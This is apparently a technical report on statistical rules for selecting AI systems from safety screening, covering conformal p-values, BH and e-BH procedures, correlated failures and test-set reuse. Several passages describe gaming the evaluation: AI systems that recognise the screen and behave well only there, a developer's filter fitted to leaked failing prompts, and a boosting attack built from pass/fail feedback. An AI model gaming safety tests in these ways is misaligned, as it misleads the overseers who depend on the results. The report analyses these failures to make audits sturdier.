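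The p-values here all depend on the same calibration set, so the proof of the BH rule for independent results doesn't cover them, but the dependence is mostly harmless. A calibration set that happens to give a bad system a small p-value tends to give the other candidates small p-values too. More systems then pass, and the bad one makes up a smaller share of them. The dependence would be harmful if a bad system tended to get a small p-value when the others got large ones. Jin and Candès prove that the BH rule's guarantee holds in full here for any number of systems. The share of false picks can still vary more from round to round than it would with independent results, because one unrepresentative calibration set can let several bad systems pass together.

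### Whether past systems resemble new ones

Exchangeability is a strict condition. It requires that if someone shuffled a candidate's complete record, including its future audit result, in with the calibration systems' records, each record would be equally likely to be the candidate's. There are several reasons to doubt that AI systems meet this condition.

New generations of AI systems can respond differently to the screen. In peralice's tests, one line about a benchmark changed Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than its predecessor's. Suppose a new generation recognises the screen and behaves well in it. All twenty candidates might then outscore every past failure. With 50 calibration systems, the method would then select all twenty, even if all of them would fail the full audit.

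Organisations also rarely choose at random which systems to audit. Jin and Candès warn that the job applicants on record from last year may be more competent than average, and that laboratories may favour certain kinds of molecule. If an organisation sends mainly suspicious-looking systems for a full audit, it will have few records of systems that looked good and then failed. Those failures should raise the p-values of strong candidates, so with few of them on record the p-values will be too small. Auditing only the systems that look good makes the p-values too large, which is safer, but the organisation will miss some good systems.

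Versions of one model are not separate draws. Fifty audits might cover ten versions of each of five models. In the extreme case, all ten versions of a model have the same score and result, so a candidate built on a sixth model has only five systems to compare with. The chance that it would fail and still outscore every past failure could be as high as 1/6, although its p-value would be 1/51. A p-value of 1/6 would be too high for it to pass at the 10 percent level, however well the other candidates did.

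Even a change in the share of bad systems can break the guarantee. If only four of 50 past systems failed, no candidate can have a p-value above 5/51, or 0.098, so every candidate passes at the 10 percent level. That is reasonable if about 8 percent of the new systems are bad too, but if half of them are bad, half of the systems that pass will be false picks.

An organisation can check for these problems by calibrating on its older audits, treating its most recently audited systems as new candidates, and counting the false picks. Many false picks would be a clear warning, but few or none among ten or fifteen systems would be only weak reassurance.

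### Repairs and what they assume

The safest fix is to audit a random sample of the current pool. Jin and Candès note that laboratories commonly test a random sample of a fixed library of molecules, and that this sampling makes the tested and untested molecules exchangeable. A site that hosts 1,000 open models could audit 200 at random and use them to choose among the other 800, with a predictor built from separate data. This would work even if many of the models were related or new, because every model had the same chance of being sampled. At the 10 percent level, at least 40 of the 800 would have to meet the selection threshold together, which is modest for a pool of that size, but an organisation with only twenty candidates cannot use this approach.

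#### Weighting past systems

If the organisation has to use its existing audits, it can give more weight to the kinds of system that are too rare among them. Jin and Candès (2023) do this in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* by replacing each count in the formula with a sum of weights.

Suppose ten of 50 calibration systems scored above 0.8, and two of those ten failed. A candidate that also scored above 0.8, but lower than both failures, has an ordinary p-value of 3/51, or 0.059. If systems scoring above 0.8 were only a quarter as likely as others to be audited, each should get a weight of four, including the candidate. The weighted p-value is (4 + 8)/(4 + 40 + 40), or 0.143. Weighting also makes the shortage of audits worse, because it raises the smallest possible p-value for this kind of candidate from 1/51 to 4/84. If all twenty candidates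 are of this kind, at least ten have to pass together instead of four.

Weighting assumes that old and new systems differ only in their mix of recorded features, and that systems with the same features are equally likely to pass the audit. A college that knows its past admission criteria may be able to rely on this assumption, but it is a poor one for a new generation of AI systems whose good screening results no longer predict passing the audit as they used to. Weighting also cannot help with a feature that no past system had.

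Errors in the estimated weights raise the paper's bound on the false discovery rate. With 20 candidates and q at 10 percent, the bound rises to 14 percent if the weights can be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, and to 39 percent if they can be wrong by a factor of two.

Weights can also break the dependence between p-values that the BH rule's guarantee relies on. Jin and Candès therefore replace the BH rule with a procedure that sets a separate limit for each candidate, based on how many systems would be selected if that candidate's p-value were zero. The procedure then drops some selections to keep the guarantee. The ordinary BH rule also kept the error rate within the target in all their experiments, and they consider it a reasonable choice in practice.

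#### Narrower comparisons

An organisation that expects a larger share of bad systems than before can leave past successes out of the calculation and divide by the number of past failures plus 1. Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove the guarantee for methods of this type in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, assuming that new bad cases are exchangeable with old bad ones, whatever their share of the pool. This method uses fewer past audits, so in the worked example A and B would each have a p-value of 1/8, and none of the five candidates would pass.

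The organisation could also compare each candidate only with past systems of the same kind, such as medical assistants with medical assistants. Candidates then have to be exchangeable only with the past systems in their group. But if 50 calibration systems are split into five equal groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, and no candidate could pass unless at least 19 of the 20 did.

Grouping by base model is more doubtful, because developers often change each version in response to the last one's audit, so the newest version is not like a random draw from the series. If a candidate is built on a new model, the organisation could keep the audit of one randomly chosen version of each past model. This assumes only that the models are exchangeable, but it could reduce 50 audits to five.

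Huo and colleagues describe a compromise in which the organisation ranks each score among systems with similar features, then calibrates on the whole set. This makes comparisons between different kinds of system fairer without raising the smallest p-value, but the whole set must still be exchangeable with the candidate.

### Results in simulations and on real data

Jin and Candès tested their method in eight simulated settings, with 20 features per case and a numerical outcome that had to exceed zero. They trained predictors on 1,000 cases, calibrated on another 1,000 and set the limit on the false discovery rate at 10 percent. Over 1,000 runs, the rate stayed within that limit in every setting with all three learning methods. The choice of learning method affected power much more than it affected the false discovery rate, and Bonferroni's correction selected almost no cases.

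They also compared ways of using the past outcomes. The most powerful was the one in the worked example, where past successes never count against a candidate. The least powerful, apart from Bonferroni's, used the gap between actual and predicted outcomes, so a past case that narrowly succeeded after a very high prediction could count against a new candidate.

The largest real dataset used to test the method had 41,127 molecules, about 3 percent of them active against HIV. With the average share of wrong choices limited to 10 percent, the method chose about 26 of roughly 8,000 new molecules, and 9.6 percent of its choices were wrong on average. It found only 8 percent of the active molecules, compared with 41 percent when the limit was 50 percent. A simpler approach, choosing every molecule that a 90 percent prediction set marks as active, made about 80 percent of the choices wrong, because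 the 90 percent applies to all the molecules, and most of those are inactive.

Another of their datasets, with 215 job applicants, is closer in size to a pool of AI systems. They used 86 of the applicants to train the predictor and 43 as new candidates. The false discovery rate again stayed within its limits, and when the limit was 20 percent, the better versions of the method found nearly all the qualified applicants.

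Gui and colleagues used the method to decide which answers from a language model to trust. Two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered trivia questions from a set of 8,000, and an answer counted as correct if its wording was close enough to a reference answer. The predictor used signs such as how well 20 answers to the same question agreed. They tried 100, 500 and 2,000 questions with known answers, kept 30 percent of them for calibration, and selected from the answers to 500 new questions.

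Over 500 repetitions, the false discovery rate stayed within every limit tested, from 5 to 95 percent. At 5 percent, the method accepted up to half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of OPT's, since OPT got about half of the questions wrong. Accepting answers based on the model's own stated confidence exceeded the limits and found fewer correct answers. On chest X-ray reports, the method stayed within its limits but had somewhat less power. In both tasks, a few hundred known cases were enough to make it useful.

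These experiments selected individual answers from one model, not whole systems. The researchers split a single dataset at random, which made the old and new cases exchangeable by design. The results are good evidence that the method works when cases are exchangeable, and that it does not need thousands of known cases. However, they do not show that audits of last year's AI systems can predict which of this year's systems will pass.

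### Several conditions at once

A full audit usually checks for more than one kind of harm. An organisation might run a separate selection for each and pass the systems that appear in all of them. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can push the share of failing systems above the limit, just as removing systems after an ordinary selection can. In one simulation with a 30 percent limit, the simpler methods had error rates of either 37.7 percent, which is too high, or 20.1 percent, which means rejecting good candidates unnecessarily. The paper's method had an error rate of 28.7 percent.

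Their main example is a drug property that must be neither too high nor too low. They build one score for the combined condition and run the BH rule once. An organisation auditing AI systems could similarly record whether each past system met every bar and predict that single result for new systems.

### Changing the plan during selection

The basic method requires the organisation to fix the predictor and the level before looking at the calibration results. Zhu and Simeone designed their menu of levels for conformal selection so that a laboratory could, for example, fill a fixed number of places for further tests. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the analyst change the ranking during selection.

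They treat selection as a process of elimination. The analyst mixes the calibration systems with the m candidates and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal, the estimated share of false picks is:

m/(n + 1) × (1 + past failures left) / (candidates left)

The analyst stops eliminating as soon as the estimate is within the limit, and the remaining candidates pass. In the worked example, elimination stops when A, B, C and one past failure are left. The estimate is then 5/20 × 2/3, or about 17 percent, so A, B and C pass, as before.

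Between removals, the analyst can reorder the remaining systems using their screening results and all data on the calibration systems that were already removed or that cleared the audit. The analyst must not know which remaining systems are candidates and which are past failures, because an analyst who knew could remove the failures and keep the candidates.

This freedom lets the analyst improve the predictor during the process, or favour variety so that the organisation does not choose many near-copies of one product. If experts audit the candidates that drop out, the analyst can use their findings to improve the predictor too. Gui and colleagues tested the interactive method on question answering and X-ray reports, using 100 to 1,000 known cases and 1,000 new ones. It stayed within its error limits and found more good outputs than the basic method, especially with only 100 known cases.

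### Choosing the predictor on the same data

Bai and Jin (2024) found in *Optimized Conformal Selection* that trying many predictors and using whichever passes the most systems drastically breaks the guarantee. Suppose 50 past systems and a new candidate all fail the audit, and an organisation tries 24 useless predictors that are unrelated to each other. The candidate outscores all 50 past systems about 2 percent of the time with any one predictor, but about 38 percent of the time with at least one of the 24. Choosing the predictor that passes the most systems tends to select one that scored the candidate highly by chance.

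Bai and Jin solve the problem by choosing a predictor separately for each candidate. They treat the candidate as one more past failure, indistinguishable from the calibration systems, and choose the predictor that would then pass the most systems. A candidate that scores well by chance therefore affects the choice no more than a past failure that scores well by chance. In eight simulated settings with 11 or 24 predictors, the best version of this method kept to the limit and found more good cases than the other valid methods.

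They also show how to use every past audit for both training and calibration. The organisation trains a new predictor for each past system and each candidate, leaving that system out and counting all the other candidates as failures. With 50 past audits and 20 candidates, it trains 70 predictors, which is easy if they are small. If the organisation instead split its 50 audits in half, the smallest p-value would be 1/26, and at least eight of the 20 candidates would have to pass together. Using all 50 for calibration reduces that number to four.

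## Correlated results from shared prompts and related models

The BH rule passes eight of the twenty systems in the running example, but the proof of its guarantee assumed independent results. Organisations usually give every system the same prompts, and many AI systems share a base model, training data or safety training. The BH guarantee still holds under the most likely kind of correlation, and the guarantees of some stricter rules hold under every kind. But correlation can concentrate the false picks in a few very bad rounds, which a limit on the average does not prevent.

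### How results become correlated

A system's true failure rate is fixed, but its test result varies by chance, depending on which prompts the organisation drew and, if the system's responses vary, which responses it produced. Systems tested on the same prompts share the first source of chance, so if the 1,000 prompts include unusually few difficult ones, every system's failure count tends to fall.

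Shared ancestry strengthens the correlation caused by shared prompts, because related systems tend to fail on the same prompts. Ancestry alone does not make results correlated, since even two copies of one model give independent results if each is tested on its own randomly drawn prompts.

Suppose two systems each fail on 1 percent of prompts and take the same test. If B is the probability that both fail on a randomly drawn prompt, the correlation between their failure counts is:

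(B − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 0.99)

| How the failures overlap | B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same prompt | 0 | −0.01 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.01% | 0 |
| Half of each system's failures | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| All failures | 1% | 1 |

The correlation can therefore be strongly positive but never strongly negative when failures are this rare.

### Evidence from capability tests

Most research on shared mistakes concerns wrong answers to exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models matched 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models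 and more options per question, pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models that shared a company or architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

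Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on at least 81 percent of questions, because both are usually right. CAPA removes this expected agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

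Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. A CAPA of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even though each comparison was between models from different developers.

Both analyses use models that developers have since replaced. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6. They measured how differently two models write by testing how well their answers to 100 open-ended prompts compress together, since texts with a similar structure compress better together. They adjusted the measure for the answers' length and mix of characters.

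Pairs of models whose writing differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity reached a wrong majority vote on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. An organisation could use such a measure to look for related models among its candidates without knowing how they were built.

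Jo, Garg and Raghavan objected in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026) that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline. If some questions are hard for every model, models will fail together on those questions even if nothing else connects them. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement on the first leaderboard disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

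The measured correlation also depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated any question that all of them missed as hard. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models on this leaderboard were really alike, but they concluded that some of the likeness on the second leaderboard was real, because the models there clustered by developer and model family.

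This dispute matters less for a selection rule than for explaining why models agree. If every system takes the same test, a prompt that is hard for all of them raises their failure counts together, whatever the reason it is hard. But the baseline matters if the organisation wants to know whether buying from different developers would help.

### Evidence from safety tests

Safety failures also overlap. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them malicious, to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An automated judge flagged harmful responses. Its labels matched one human reviewer's on 95 percent of a sample and another's on 93 percent.

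At least one of the seven models failed on each of 509 prompts. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, their failures would have been spread over about 1,370 prompts. All seven failed on 18 prompts, which would almost never happen by chance. The published counts imply that when one model failed on a prompt, an average of at least two of the other six also failed on it, compared with about 0.2 if failures were independent.

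Much of this overlap probably reflects prompts that are difficult for any model, but some is specific to a model family. All three Gemma models failed on 43 prompts that caused no failures in the other two families. Another 159 prompts caused only one model to fail, so the models' failures were far from identical.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of ancestry from that of the prompts. They trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into complying. Results were almost perfectly correlated between models that came from the same pretraining run but saw the safety training examples in a different order. The correlation fell to about 0.8 for models from separate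 runs on the same data, and was only slightly lower for models trained on different data.

Even distantly related models failed on many of the same prompts, probably because some jailbreaks work on almost any model and because all the models had received the same safety training. Sharing a pretraining run added much more to the correlation than sharing data did. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one group of models, the extra similarity among models from the same run stayed about the same. Their largest models had one billion parameters. The correlations are between failure rates over 20 responses per prompt, and they would be lower for counts based on a single response.

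A shared judge can add to the correlation. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Both results concern capability questions, but a safety judge could likewise miss failures in every system built on its own base model.

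### The correlation that the BH rule tolerates

In 2001, Benjamini and the statistician Daniel Yekutieli proved that the BH guarantee holds under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. The subset is the systems that fail the bar. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, give a slightly weaker version of the definition:

For every bad system j and every increasing set A, the probability that the list of p-values is in A, given that pⱼ ≤ x, never falls as x rises.

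A set of p-value lists is increasing if raising any p-value in one of its lists always gives another list in the set. For example, the lists for which at most three systems pass the BH rule form an increasing set, because raising p-values never lets more systems pass. The condition roughly means that a good result for a bad system never makes good results for the other systems less likely. It holds when the results are independent and also when they are identical.

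Like the proof for independent results, this one adds up each bad system's average contribution to the share of false picks. Let R be the number of systems that pass, and let cᵣ = qr/m be the BH limit at rank r. System j's contribution is:

Σᵣ (1/r) × Pr(pⱼ ≤ cᵣ) × Pr(R = r | pⱼ ≤ cᵣ)

The probability that pⱼ is at most cᵣ is itself at most qr/m, so the contribution is no more than q/m times the sum of the last factors. That sum must be at most 1 for the guarantee to hold. Each of its terms is a difference:

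Pr(R ≤ r | pⱼ ≤ cᵣ) − Pr(R ≤ r − 1 | pⱼ ≤ cᵣ)

Under PRDS, replacing cᵣ with the smaller limit cᵣ₋₁ cannot increase the second probability. The second probability then equals the first probability in the previous term, so adding the terms cancels everything except the final probability, which is 1. Each bad system therefore contributes at most q/m, just as it does when the results are independent.

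Shared prompts do not guarantee PRDS. Suppose one system fails only on medical questions and another only on legal ones. A test with more medical questions than usual will tend to have slightly fewer legal ones, so when the first system fails more often than usual, the second will tend to fail slightly less often. With failure rates near 1 percent, the correlation between any two systems cannot be lower than about −0.01, so a violation of this kind is probably minor. But PRDS is a condition on all the systems together, so pairwise correlations cannot establish it.

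Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, calls the PRDS condition quite restrictive and notes that the BH rule appears valid in many practical cases that do not satisfy it. An organisation with a shared test can reasonably expect the BH limit to hold approximately, but has no proof that it will.

If PRDS holds only among the bad systems, with no assumption about how their results relate to those of the good ones, the proven limit is much weaker. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* cites Weijie Su's bound of q + q × ln(1/q), which is 33 percent when the level q is 10 percent. To bring the limit back to 10 percent, the organisation would have to run the BH rule at about 2 percent, which passes five of the twenty systems.

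### Rules that work under any correlation

#### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

With no assumption about correlation, the proven upper limit on the expected share of unsafe systems among those the BH rule selects is q multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of systems tested. For twenty systems the sum is about 3.6, so setting q to 10 percent guarantees only that the expected share is at most about 36 percent.

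The sum comes from the worst case. The p-value of a system at the bar falls between the BH limits for ranks r − 1 and r with probability q/m. When it does, the system can pass only if at least r systems pass in total. In the worst case, exactly r pass every time this happens, so the system makes up 1/r of those that pass. Adding q/m × 1/r over all the ranks gives q/m times the sum.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides q by this sum and then applies the BH rule. In the example, this lowers the level from 10 percent to 2.78 percent. The fifth-smallest p-value, 0.0027, is below its limit of 0.0069, so five systems pass. The two systems with three failures narrowly miss because their p-values of 0.0101 exceed the limit of 0.0097.

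#### The e-BH rule

The e-BH rule needs no correction for correlated results. It ranks the e-values, which measure the strength of the evidence that each system meets the bar, from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq) and passes the systems with the k largest e-values.

Wang and Ramdas prove the guarantee with an argument like the one for the menu of levels. If R systems pass, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR). The share 1/R that a false pick j adds to the false discovery proportion is therefore limited by its own e-value:

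1/R ≤ q × Eⱼ / m

Adding this up over the m₀ bad systems, whose e-values average at most 1, gives:

FDR ≤ (m₀/m) × q

The proof holds however the systems' results are correlated, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated. The prompts within each system's test must still be independent for the e-values in the example to be valid. Small errors in the e-values weaken the limit only slightly. If bad systems' e-values could average 1.1 instead of 1, a limit of 10 percent would become 11 percent.

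At 10 percent, the rule passes the same five systems as the menu and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The two systems with three failures each again do not pass, because their e-values are 24 and the rule requires 28.6.

The number of passes depends on the alternative failure rate that the organisation fixed before testing. The chosen rate of 0.2 percent gives five passes, but 0.3 percent would have given seven and 0.5 percent three.

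#### Closed procedures

*The e-Partitioning Principle* and *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) show how to improve both rules without adding assumptions. The improved rules never pass fewer systems than the originals and sometimes pass more.

The closed version of e-BH considers every possible set S of bad systems. It allows the organisation to pass a set of systems only if, for every S:

average e-value in S ≥ (share of the passed systems that are in S) / q

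One of these sets contains exactly the systems that really are bad. For that set, the inequality means the false discovery proportion is at most q times the set's average e-value. That average has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most q.

Seven of the twenty systems pass this rule. The margin is smallest if the bad systems are the two with three failures and the twelve with five or more. Two of the seven passing systems would then be bad, so the bad systems' average e-value must be at least (2/7)/0.1, or about 2.9, and it is about 3.6. An eighth system would not pass, because if it and the last twelve were the bad ones, their average e-value would be 0.46, below the required 1.25.

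Goeman's closed BH rule also improves on the ordinary BH rule when PRDS holds. At the 10 percent level, it increased selections from 12 to 15 among 34 hypotheses, and from 1,139 to 1,214 among 4,289. It makes no additional selections in the running example.

| Rule, at 10% | Correlation it allows | Systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| BH | PRDS | 8 |
| Closed BH | PRDS | 8 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 5 |
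| Closed Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 7 |
| e-BH | Any | 5 |
| Closed e-BH | Any | 7 |

An organisation that cannot justify PRDS therefore gives up only one system in this example if it uses a closed rule.

### Twenty copies of one system

A valid limit on the false discovery rate can still hide a serious risk. Suppose twenty vendors unknowingly sell the same underlying system. The system is exactly at the bar, so it counts as bad under the null hypothesis. It always gives the same response to the same prompt, so all twenty copies get the same failure count on a shared test.

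Because the p-values are identical, the BH rule passes every copy if the p-value is below 0.10, the limit at the last rank, and none otherwise. Five failures give a p-value of 0.066, and six give 0.129. All twenty copies pass if the system has five or fewer failures, which happens in 6.6 percent of rounds. The false discovery rate is therefore 6.6 percent, within the 10 percent limit, but the share of false picks in any one round is either zero or 100 percent.

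Other pools with the same kind of guarantee are much less dangerous. In the table below, every system is exactly at the safety bar, and results from different families are independent.

| Pool | Chance that anything passes | Fewest that can pass together | Average bad systems passed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty unrelated systems | 5.3% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Four families of five copies | 4.2% | 5 | 0.24 |
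| One family of twenty copies | 6.6% | 20 | 1.3 |

The false discovery rate equals the chance that any system passes, so it is similar in all three pools. But the organisation deploys, on average, more than twenty times as many bad systems when the systems are all copies.

Correlation can reduce the chance of making at least one mistake. With a fixed cutoff of four failures, at least one of twenty independent systems at the bar passes 44 percent of the time. Twenty copies of one system pass only 2.9 percent of the time, but when they do, all twenty passes are mistakes, so the lower chance of error is less reassuring. Mandujano Reyes found a smaller reduction in simulated comparisons of four models on the same 400 questions, where the chance of at least one false claim was 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for independent comparisons.

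Adding good systems to the pool makes the bad rounds less extreme. Suppose ten excellent systems always pass, and the other ten are copies of the system at the bar. In 6.6 percent of rounds, all ten copies pass and half of the twenty deployed systems are bad. In the other rounds, no deployed system is bad. If the ten bad systems had independent results instead, at least one would pass in about 25 percent of rounds, but usually only one of the eleven deployed systems would be bad.

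A hospital that screened twenty copies at the bar once would have a 6.6 percent chance of buying only bad systems. A company that screened a new pool of twenty every year would have about a 50 percent chance of doing so at least once within ten years.

A stricter rule makes the disaster rarer but does not change its size. It also makes the organisation more likely to reject twenty good copies.

| Rule, at 10% | Most failures allowed | Chance that all twenty copies pass at the bar | Chance that all twenty pass at a 0.2% failure rate |
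|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 5 | 6.6% | 98% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli or e-BH | 3 | 1.0% | 86% |
| Holm | 2 | 0.27% | 68% |

### Ways to reduce the risk

#### Fresh prompts for each system

Drawing separate prompts for each system removes the correlation from sharing a test, even between identical copies. The ordinary BH proof then applies, and twenty copies at the bar behave like the twenty unrelated systems in the table. If one copy passes and nineteen fail, the organisation also has good reason to doubt the pass.

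This requires 20,000 prompts instead of 1,000, although the number of responses to score stays the same. Dividing the existing 1,000 prompts among the systems would give each only 50, which is too few because even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.61. All the prompts must also come from the right population. If all twenty samples came from an unusually easy source, every system would look safer than it is. A judge that misses the same failures in every system would have the same effect. Fresh prompts also prevent the dependence created when developers learn from earlier results on the same test.

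Separate prompts make it harder to compare systems with each other. In Mandujano Reyes's data on six models, using the same questions reduced the standard error of the difference between two models by nearly a fifth. This is a good reason for an organisation to share prompts if it wants to rank systems, but not if it only needs to compare each one with a fixed bar.

#### One representative per family

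The organisation could instead test one system from each family and deploy only that one. A lucky result would then let through one bad system rather than twenty. The organisation could also test the chosen system with all the prompts it would have used on the relatives. A system with a failure rate of 0.5 percent has about a 62 percent chance of five or fewer failures in 1,000 prompts, but it would almost certainly pass a test with 20,000.

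The organisation should choose the representative before testing, or at random. If it tests the whole family and enters only the best result, it is selecting for luck again.

Approving the untested relatives as well would be risky, because even when related models are similar enough to fail together, one can meet the bar while another misses it. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the larger Qwen model gave harmful responses 1.5 percent of the time and the smaller one 3.1 percent, so only the larger model would have met a 2 percent bar on those prompts.

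Identifying the families may also be difficult, because vendors do not always disclose which model they use. Chang and colleagues matched every model in their main experiment to its sibling from the same pretraining run by comparing which prompts broke each model, and a small random set of prompts was usually enough. But the siblings had received the same type of safety training, so the method may not recognise a model that a vendor has heavily modified.

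#### Limits on the share in a single round

An organisation that screens only a few times can limit the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the share of false picks exceeds a chosen figure. Under the BH rule, twenty copies at the bar would push that probability above a 5 percent limit, because in 6.6 percent of rounds every pick is false. The version of Lehmann and Romano's method described earlier assumes that the bad systems' results are independent of the good ones', which a shared test does not ensure.

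The bounds based on Holm's method hold under any correlation, so the earlier limit of three bad systems among the best eight still applies. Three out of eight is not very reassuring, but unlike the 10 percent BH limit, it applies to the round the organisation ran.

If the organisation still wants to deploy several related systems, it can release one first and watch it closely. A serious failure would be a reason to hold back the others, which probably have the same weakness.

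## Reusing a test set after its results are known

Good test prompts are expensive, so an organisation will want to use them more than once. A developer whose system fails will usually change it and ask for another test. If the organisation runs the same 1,000 prompts again, the measured failure rate may be much lower than the true one, because the developer built the new version with some knowledge of those prompts. Reuse is called adaptive when earlier results on a test set influence which systems developers build or submit.

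### Fixed systems and adapted systems

An organisation can test twenty systems on the same prompts without invalidating any p-value if all the systems existed before it drew the prompts. The systems' results are correlated, but rules such as e-BH and Benjamini–Yekutieli allow for that.

A test can make a system look safer than it is if earlier results on the same prompts influenced the system. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2 percent of requests, including 20 of the 1,000 test prompts, and the organisation sends the developer a list of those 20. The developer adds a filter that refuses exactly those requests. The new version has no failures on the test, which gives it a p-value of 0.00004 and an e-value of 3,129, but it still fails on about 2 percent of real requests.

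A bad system should get a p-value that small in at most 0.004 percent of tests, but this method produces one every time. The e-value for a bad system should average at most 1, but here it is always 3,129. If twenty developers did the same, the BH and e-BH rules would both pass all twenty systems, and the false discovery rate would be 100 percent. The e-BH rule allows e-values to be correlated, but it still requires each one to be valid.

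A developer can also overfit without seeing any of the prompts. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a "boosting attack" on machine learning competitions that uses only the scores of earlier submissions. In a version for the safety test, a developer might start with two models that each fail on 20 of the 1,000 prompts, with no prompt failed by both. The developer submits 200 routers, each of which randomly assigns every possible request to one of the two models, and learns only whether each router failed fewer than 20 times. It then builds a router that sends each request to the model that most of the successful routers chose for it.

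The final router fails on only about four of the 1,000 prompts, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. It still fails on 2 percent of new requests, because the votes carry no information about prompts outside the test. A fixed system with a 2 percent failure rate would do this well in about one test in 67,000.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the problem of reusing a test set after its results are known from those of picking the luckiest candidate and testing over many rounds. The latter two arise even with fresh prompts, and a Bonferroni correction handles them by accounting for the number of tests. But when developers adapt to earlier results, correcting for the number of tests run is not enough, because the organisation might have tested many other systems if those results had been different.

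### Counting the possible feedback

The correction for reuse is to count every system the developer could have built in response to the results. Ten pass/fail results can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Each leads to one particular next system, so there are at most 1,024 systems to count. If the developer makes some choices at random, the same argument applies to each way those choices could turn out.

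Each of these 1,024 possible systems is fixed in advance, in the sense that the developer's plan determines it without reference to the prompts. Any one of them that is bad therefore gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. The chance that the developer ends up with a bad system and a p-value that small is at most the sum of these probabilities, or 1,024 × t. The corrected p-value is therefore:

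corrected p = number of possible histories × p

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result. It holds however the developer uses the feedback, so the organisation does not need to know the developer's plan.

In the running example, the correction raises the p-value of a system with no failures from 0.00004 to 0.044, which still passes a single test at the 0.05 threshold. A system with one failure has a corrected p-value of 0.49. If all twenty developers had seen ten pass/fail results, the correction would reduce the number of systems below 0.05 from eight to one.

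The correction also reduces power. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent has a 95 percent chance of passing the uncorrected test, which allows up to four failures in 1,000 prompts, but only about a 14 percent chance of passing the corrected test, which allows none. Lengthening the test to 3,000 prompts restores the lost power. The corrected test then allows up to ten failures, and the same system passes about 96 percent of the time.

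Each extra pass/fail result doubles the correction, and a system can offset each doubling by completing about 69 more prompts without a failure. After ten results, it needs to complete 988 prompts without a failure instead of 299. The increase is modest because the probability of having no failures falls exponentially as the test gets longer.

More detailed feedback requires a larger correction. The exact number of failures on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, so reporting it once requires almost the same correction as reporting ten pass/fail results. Reporting two such counts requires a correction factor of about a million.

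The count must also include everything the developer could have learned from other people's results. If twenty developers each receive ten pass/fail results and the organisation publishes them all, each developer has seen 200 results. Its next system would then need 14,092 clean prompts instead of 988.

#### When most results are failures

Some histories are impossible under the organisation's rules, and leaving them out can make the correction much smaller. Suppose a developer may keep submitting new versions until one passes, and then must stop. If ten versions have failed, the developer can have seen only one history. The organisation could have tested at most eleven systems in total, so it can multiply the p-value by 11 instead of 1,024. A system with no failures on the test set then has a corrected p-value of about 0.0005, and even a system with two failures has one of about 0.03.

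Eleven attempts would need this same correction even if each used fresh prompts. Reusing the prompts requires no further correction, as long as the developer learns only that each earlier version failed and the organisation applies the corrected cutoff from the first attempt.

Dwork and colleagues use this idea in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about a test set until it has given a fixed number of yeses. With 100 answers and at most two yeses, there are 5,051 possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The boosting attack needs many yeses and many noes. If the organisation had told the developer only whether each router had four or fewer failures, nearly every answer would have been no, and the developer would have learned almost nothing.

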